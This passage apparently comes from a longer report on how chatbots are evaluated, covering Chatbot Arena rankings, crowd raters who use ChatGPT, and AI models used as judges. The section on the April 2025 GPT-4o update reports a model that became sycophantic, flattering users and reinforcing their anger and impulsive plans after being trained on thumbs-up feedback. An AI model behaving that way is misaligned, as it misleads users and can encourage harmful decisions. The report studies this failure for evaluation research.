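The operators had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used above for 27 variants gives about 14. New votes after the release dilute the lucky early ones, so the advantage fades.

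If the variants really differ, the gain lasts. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is reasonable if votes measure quality. But if voters overvalue length or flattery, a developer with 27 variants can find the one that benefits most from that bias.

They also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy in March 2024 that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. The policy was less clear that developers could test many models at once, and Arena promised to say so explicitly. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address the discarded scores.

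Companies with more models on the site also receive more of its conversations, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that the test had only 500 questions and used an AI judge, so it did not show a gain on the live site.

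Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But developers can still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be permanent.

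### Voters become harder to please

Arena's ratings, like any win rate, don't measure whether people were satisfied. Votes for "both are bad" come closer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the average share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Voters had become less satisfied with both models, but in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of votes that named a winner.

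The increase also appeared among people who voted over at least a month, so it did not come only from new and harsher voters. The researchers identified people by internet address, which several people can share. They controlled for the questions' language, topic and difficulty but had no access to the text.

By August 2024, the average model would have beaten the average model of May 2023 in about 78 per cent of battles, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent. Smith and colleagues had warned that Likert ratings from different periods may not be comparable. These votes suggest that even the same people's standards rise as chatbots improve.

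### Checking facts and watching users

Voters can't easily judge a claim about a subject they don't know. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. A program extracts the checkable claims from each reply, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins that battle on accuracy. Votes count for 75 per cent of the combined ranking and accuracy for 25, unless the reader chooses other weights.

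In general conversations, the system classified 87 per cent of claims as true, and replies averaged five claims. If errors were independent, about half of all replies with five claims would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in bad replies, so the real share is likely lower.

Models' accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with voters' preferences. OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level as accuracy counted for more, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Ranking by accuracy alone would not make sense either, because a model that refuses to say anything can be perfectly accurate. The fact-checkers are AI systems and can make mistakes.

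Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks, such as writing software, partly by whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals reflect usefulness better than a vote on appearance does, but they need careful definition. One score measured how well a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none received no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

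### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the clearest sign that immediate approval can differ from usefulness. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

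Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test before the release specifically measured.

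OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update to GPT-4o because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update based on positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An attention check would not have helped, because these users were not careless. They reported what they liked, and people can like a reply that encourages a bad decision. InstructGPT's contractors followed written instructions and judged replies to other people's requests. ChatGPT's users were judging replies about themselves, and someone who has just heard that their plan is excellent would find it hard to mark the reply down.

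OpenAI published no figures on how much users had preferred the update and did not measure whether it left them worse off. The release combined several changes, so the signal from users' thumbs ratings may have been only part of the cause. The episode still shows that a model can do well with users and have a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when user tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its process and said it would give more weight to the impressions of people who talk to a model at length.

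## Paid raters who use AI, and AI used as the rater (2026)

Visitors to Arena have no reason to let a chatbot vote for them, but paid crowd workers can finish a task faster by asking ChatGPT which of two replies is better. If they do, the researcher gets a model's opinion instead of a person's.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers on Prolific use AI by looking at what the workers had typed into ChatGPT while they had a task open. Earlier estimates ranged from 0 to 35 per cent and relied on workers' own admissions or on programs that try to recognise AI-written text.

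### Matching ChatGPT histories to platform records

In the winter of 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared their ChatGPT histories for a separate study. In July and August, Sehgal and colleagues invited the same people to upload their Prolific records, which give the start and completion time of every task. Of the 425 who did, 408 had usable records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

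The researchers then matched the two sets of records by time. In 12,564 submissions (1.76 per cent), the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and completing the task. Because those messages might have been unrelated to the task, the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for, based on each exchange and the study's title. The model classified 7,100 submissions (1.00 per cent) as involving such help. One of the researchers coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88 (Cohen's kappa 0.76). The model's errors cannot change the result much, because the share would be only 1.76 per cent even if every overlapping submission had involved help.

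The researchers detected no rise over the three years. They also surveyed a separate group of 2,500 Prolific workers, and the table compares the two sets of results.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Surveyed workers who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| The same, estimated without asking anyone directly | 14.2% |
| Observed workers who had used ChatGPT on at least one submission | 68.4% |
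| Observed workers who had used it on at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Observed submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |

The second row comes from a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Workers see a few harmless statements about their time on Prolific and report only how many are true. Some lists also contain the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." If the average count were 1.30 without that statement and 1.44 with it, about 14 per cent of workers must have counted it as true.

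The survey probably understates how many workers have tried AI on a study. In a follow-up sample of the surveyed workers, 63 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408 observed workers, at least 43 per cent of everyone surveyed would have used it on a study. Some may have forgotten doing so, since the observed workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each and even a rare habit would show up once in that many.

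Twenty-one of the 408 workers, or 5 per cent, made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, compared with fewer than seven each for the other 387. Even these 21 used ChatGPT on only 5 or 6 per cent of their submissions, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

### What the matching could miss

The study counted only ChatGPT use. Of the 408 workers, 76.5 per cent said they used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories. However, everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, while more than a third of the surveyed workers did not. It is unclear which of these limitations has the larger effect. The researchers also could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote.

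Workers who did not donate their histories are harder to account for. Of 2,884 workers who qualified for the earlier study, only 767 completed it and donated a history. Sehgal and colleagues compared the 425 who later uploaded their Prolific records with the 342 who did not, and found almost identical ChatGPT use, with a median of about one conversation every four days. They could not make that comparison for the other 2,117, who shared no history. Workers who regularly let ChatGPT do their tasks may be the least willing to share their histories.

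A few people produce most of the assisted submissions, so the estimated rate would be too low if some of them were missing from the sample. If workers like the top 21 were half as likely to donate as everyone else, adding the missing 21 would raise the overall rate from 1.0 to about 1.5 per cent. Even if every worker on the platform had used ChatGPT as much as those 21, the rate would be below 6 per cent.

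Other researchers have reported much higher figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of AI in up to 45 per cent of submissions in one laboratory's studies, including the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". It also cites an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of workers used AI to summarise scientific text, a task where using AI is tempting, despite being asked not to. These figures are the highest each group saw, while the 1 per cent is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds.

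Some of the high figures also count people instead of submissions. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. This is compatible with language model use in 1 per cent of submissions.

The average may understate how much chatbot raters use ChatGPT. ChatGPT use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and careful rating work, such as labelling every reply in a long conversation, is often both.

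### Ratings have no wording to check

Of the AI-assisted submissions, 57.5 per cent involved a free-form answer, 52.6 per cent involved a bounded one, and some involved both. A bounded answer must fit a format the researcher set in advance, such as a choice, a rating, a yes or no, or a number. Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons consist almost entirely of bounded answers.

Prolific offers researchers an optional detector for answers that workers have copied from a chatbot, but it covers only open-ended text. About half of the assisted submissions therefore contained answers outside its scope. Ratings would give such a detector little to work with, since a 4 out of 5 looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. The study gives no separate figure for rating tasks because it grouped them with questions about attitudes and personal experiences. This combined group made up 55.1 per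 cent of the assisted submissions.

Attention checks are a poor defence against raters who use AI, because they are designed to catch workers who have not read the task. A chatbot can tick a particular box when told to, and it would easily mark down the gibberish of the Dublin team's broken chatbot. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI respondents can pass standard attention checks.

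Researchers also approved ChatGPT-assisted submissions for payment almost as often as others, at 99.6 per cent compared with 99.7 per cent. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI, though with a sample that small, a true rejection rate of up to about 5 per cent could easily produce no rejections. Still, few researchers will notice anything odd about a plausible rating, so they are unlikely to reject it.

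How raters' use of AI affects a study's results depends on the answers the AI gives. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help on 10 per cent of submissions shrank an effect from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36, as random clicking would. In another simulation, AI help on 4.4 per cent of submissions inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. If raters used AI on 1 per cent of submissions, either distortion would usually be small compared with the sampling error of a study with 100 conversations per chatbot. AI help could still favour one chatbot over another if the assisting model consistently rated a certain style higher, and adding more raters would not remove that bias.

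### What the platforms promise

Platforms have concentrated on a different threat, AI agents that complete whole surveys without a person. Prolific promises researchers credit worth double the cost of any submission that its bot check flags as "low authenticity" (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). The offer covers studies published after 31 March 2026 that use the check and one of four supported survey tools. The check combines more than 20 signals, including mouse movements and pace, and works with any type of question.

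Under the conditions of its guarantee, Prolific pays only for submissions that its own check has flagged, although the slogan promises double the money back "for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that escapes the check, nor does it cover a person who copies answers from ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), Prolific has also experimented with questions that an AI agent could probably answer but a person should not be able to. A correct answer to these questions is suspicious, whereas in a usual attention check a wrong answer is.

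A study funded by Prolific suggests that AI agents are still rare in online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's check flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 125 agent surveys, the trial can't rule out a miss rate of about 2 per cent, or a higher rate for kinds of agent it did not include.

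Westwood declined to collaborate on the study, citing Prolific's financial interest in the result. He also said nobody outside could verify it, because the company has not given external researchers access to the check. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which gives some support to the study's conclusion. When the researchers gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, who led the study and works for Prolific, therefore thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. By the same reasoning, a worker who relies on a good chatbot may look unusually conscientious.

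Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. It had stopped accepting new customers on 30 July. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) reported the plan in August. Persona-Chat, ConvAI2 and the Dublin experiments all recruited their raters there, so nobody can now repeat them with the same pool of workers.

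### Language models as judges

Many researchers now openly use AI as the rater. They give a language model the conversation, the reply and a rubric (written instructions on what to look for and how to score it). The model returns a label or a score in a fixed format. To check the model's ratings, the researchers have people label a sample of the same replies, then calculate agreement between the model and the people as they would between two people.

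*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test voice assistants in conversations with three other speakers. In one task, three simulated people argue about which continent has the most countries, then ask the assistant who is right. Karen has said Africa and Mia has said Europe. The assistant's answer passes if the person it names made the same claim, whether or not the claim is true. "It's Africa, so Karen is correct" passes, and "It's Africa, so Mia is correct" fails.

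Shih and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. To check it, they recruited 13 graduate students and collected three labels for each of 280 replies. Krippendorff's alpha among the students was 0.745, and Cohen's kappa between GPT-5 and the students' majority vote was 0.646. They conclude that the judge is reliable and substantially aligned with people.

GPT-5 was probably less accurate than a student, though. Suppose each reply has a right label, half of the replies should pass, and the students make independent mistakes. An alpha of 0.745 then means that each student was right about 93 per cent of the time. Another student of the same skill would have a kappa of about 0.84 with the majority vote. GPT-5's kappa of 0.646 would mean it was right about 83 per cent of the time, making more than twice as many mistakes as a student.

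The instructions may explain part of this gap. The students had to fail any reply that did not state both an answer and the name of the speaker it agreed with, and GPT-5's rubric did not spell out that rule.

Shih and colleagues also had three other models judge 720 of the items, including some from a question-answering task. The models' kappas with GPT-5 were between 0.77 and 0.83, higher than GPT-5's kappa with the students. For the argument task alone, they were between 0.71 and 0.78. The comparison with the students is rough because the samples differ. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement between an AI judge and people.

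### Specific questions and general impressions

AI judges usually agree with people more closely on specific questions than on general impressions, as five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) show. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) graded spoken assistants against written rubrics. In *NC-Bench* (2026), judges classified what a reply did, such as whether it repeated or paraphrased something when a user asked to hear it again. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested assistants that carry out requests by calling other software, and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tested assistants that write code over several messages. In *T1-Bench* (2026), people and an AI judge rated 60 conversations from 1 to 5.

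| Benchmark | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *NC-Bench* | Whether the reply was an acceptable response | kappa 0.90 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Whether the reply met the rubric | kappa 0.87 (best judge) |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness, on three points | weighted kappa 0.70 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the assistant completed the task | kappa 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | weighted kappa 0.53 |
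| *T1-Bench* | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | rank correlation 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence, on three points | weighted kappa 0.51 |
| *T1-Bench* | Coherence, from 1 to 5 | rank correlation 0.46 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and a rank correlation ignores how strict the judge is, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the lowest figures are mostly for the broad qualities that Likert ratings measure. Human raters also find these hard to judge. In *T1-Bench*, their alpha was 0.687 for coherence and 0.657 for helpfulness. Naturalness is an exception, with a kappa of 0.70, although human raters in other studies have disagreed badly about it.

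A judge's quality scores may also be a poor measure of usefulness. *ToolTurns* found a correlation of only 0.23 between the ranking of models by the judge's quality scores and the ranking by completed tasks. Every assistant completed fewer than 40% of the dialogues.

AI judges, like crowd workers, are more dependable for ranking chatbots than for scoring single conversations. The *Dialogue SWE-Bench* judge ranked 84.3 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order as people for coherence, and all pairs for naturalness. In *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and a small Llama model rated how closely computer-generated spoken dialogues followed a given storyline, on a scale of 1 to 5.

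| Source of the dialogues | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 4.17 | 3.88 |
| First version of the researchers' model | 3.00 | 2.68 |
| Second version | 2.68 | 2.33 |

The judge scored about 0.3 points lower than people throughout but ranked the systems in the same order. With only three systems, a random order would match one time in six, so the agreement on individual dialogues is better evidence. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.507 between the judge and people and 0.517 between one person and another, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

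*Judge's Verdict* (2025) used agreement between people as the standard for 54 AI judges. Three people labelled each of 1,994 items, with an average kappa of 0.801 between them, and 27 of the AI judges reached a comparable level. Four of those 27 agreed with people more consistently than the people agreed with one another. A judge can do this simply by always siding with the majority, as in the InstructGPT calculation.

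### How few people stand behind the checks

*NC-Bench* checked its judge against one annotator, who labelled 60 replies. The two agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 57 cases, or 95 per cent, but with so few replies the true rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 98 per cent. With only one annotator, a reader also cannot tell whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed. The *T1-Bench* correlation of 0.46, from 60 conversations, has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.64.

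A large sample does not help if the check covers the wrong task. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge at Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain, that scores about 50,000 chatbot exchanges a day. Paying people to do this would cost about $46,500 a day at $0.93 per rating, the cost of one rating of a whole conversation in the ABC-Eval study, though single exchanges would take less time to rate.

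Four annotators checked the judge on 12,980 exchanges. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for sorting exchanges by what the customer wanted and which products they concerned. People found 89 per cent of its translation results acceptable. The judge also scores helpfulness, truthfulness and clarity, but the paper reports no comparison between those scores and people's. Only one annotator labelled each exchange, so the researchers could not calculate how far the annotators agreed. They acknowledge this and recommend having more than one person label the same exchanges in future.

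### When the human labels come from a chatbot

All of these checks assume that the human labels came from people. If an annotator asked a chatbot for the answers, the comparison partly measures how much one language model agrees with another.

A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose replies split evenly between pass and fail, and an AI judge agrees with careful people 75 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.50. Suppose also that it agrees with another chatbot 92 per cent of the time, about the rate between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *MP-Bench*. If workers took 45 per cent of their labels from that chatbot, the highest share in the 2025 paper on AI pollution, overall agreement would be

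0.55 × 75 + 0.45 × 92 = 82.7 per cent,

and the kappa would rise to 0.65. A mediocre judge would now look fairly good. If workers took 1 per cent of their labels from the chatbot, the kappa would still be 0.50 after rounding.

When raters take their labels from a chatbot, the kappa between an AI judge and those raters rises. Agreement among the raters also rises if several of them use similar chatbots. Neither increase gives a researcher a reason to check the data. Careless clicking is easier to notice because random labels lower the judge's kappa.

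The average rate of 1 per cent is limited reassurance for small panels, because AI use is so concentrated among a few workers. If one of three annotators takes every label from a chatbot, a third of the labels are the chatbot's, and its label decides the majority vote whenever the other two annotators disagree. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track signs of poor quality for each worker across many studies, as well as checking single answers. That would suit annotation work, where the same few people may supply thousands of labels.
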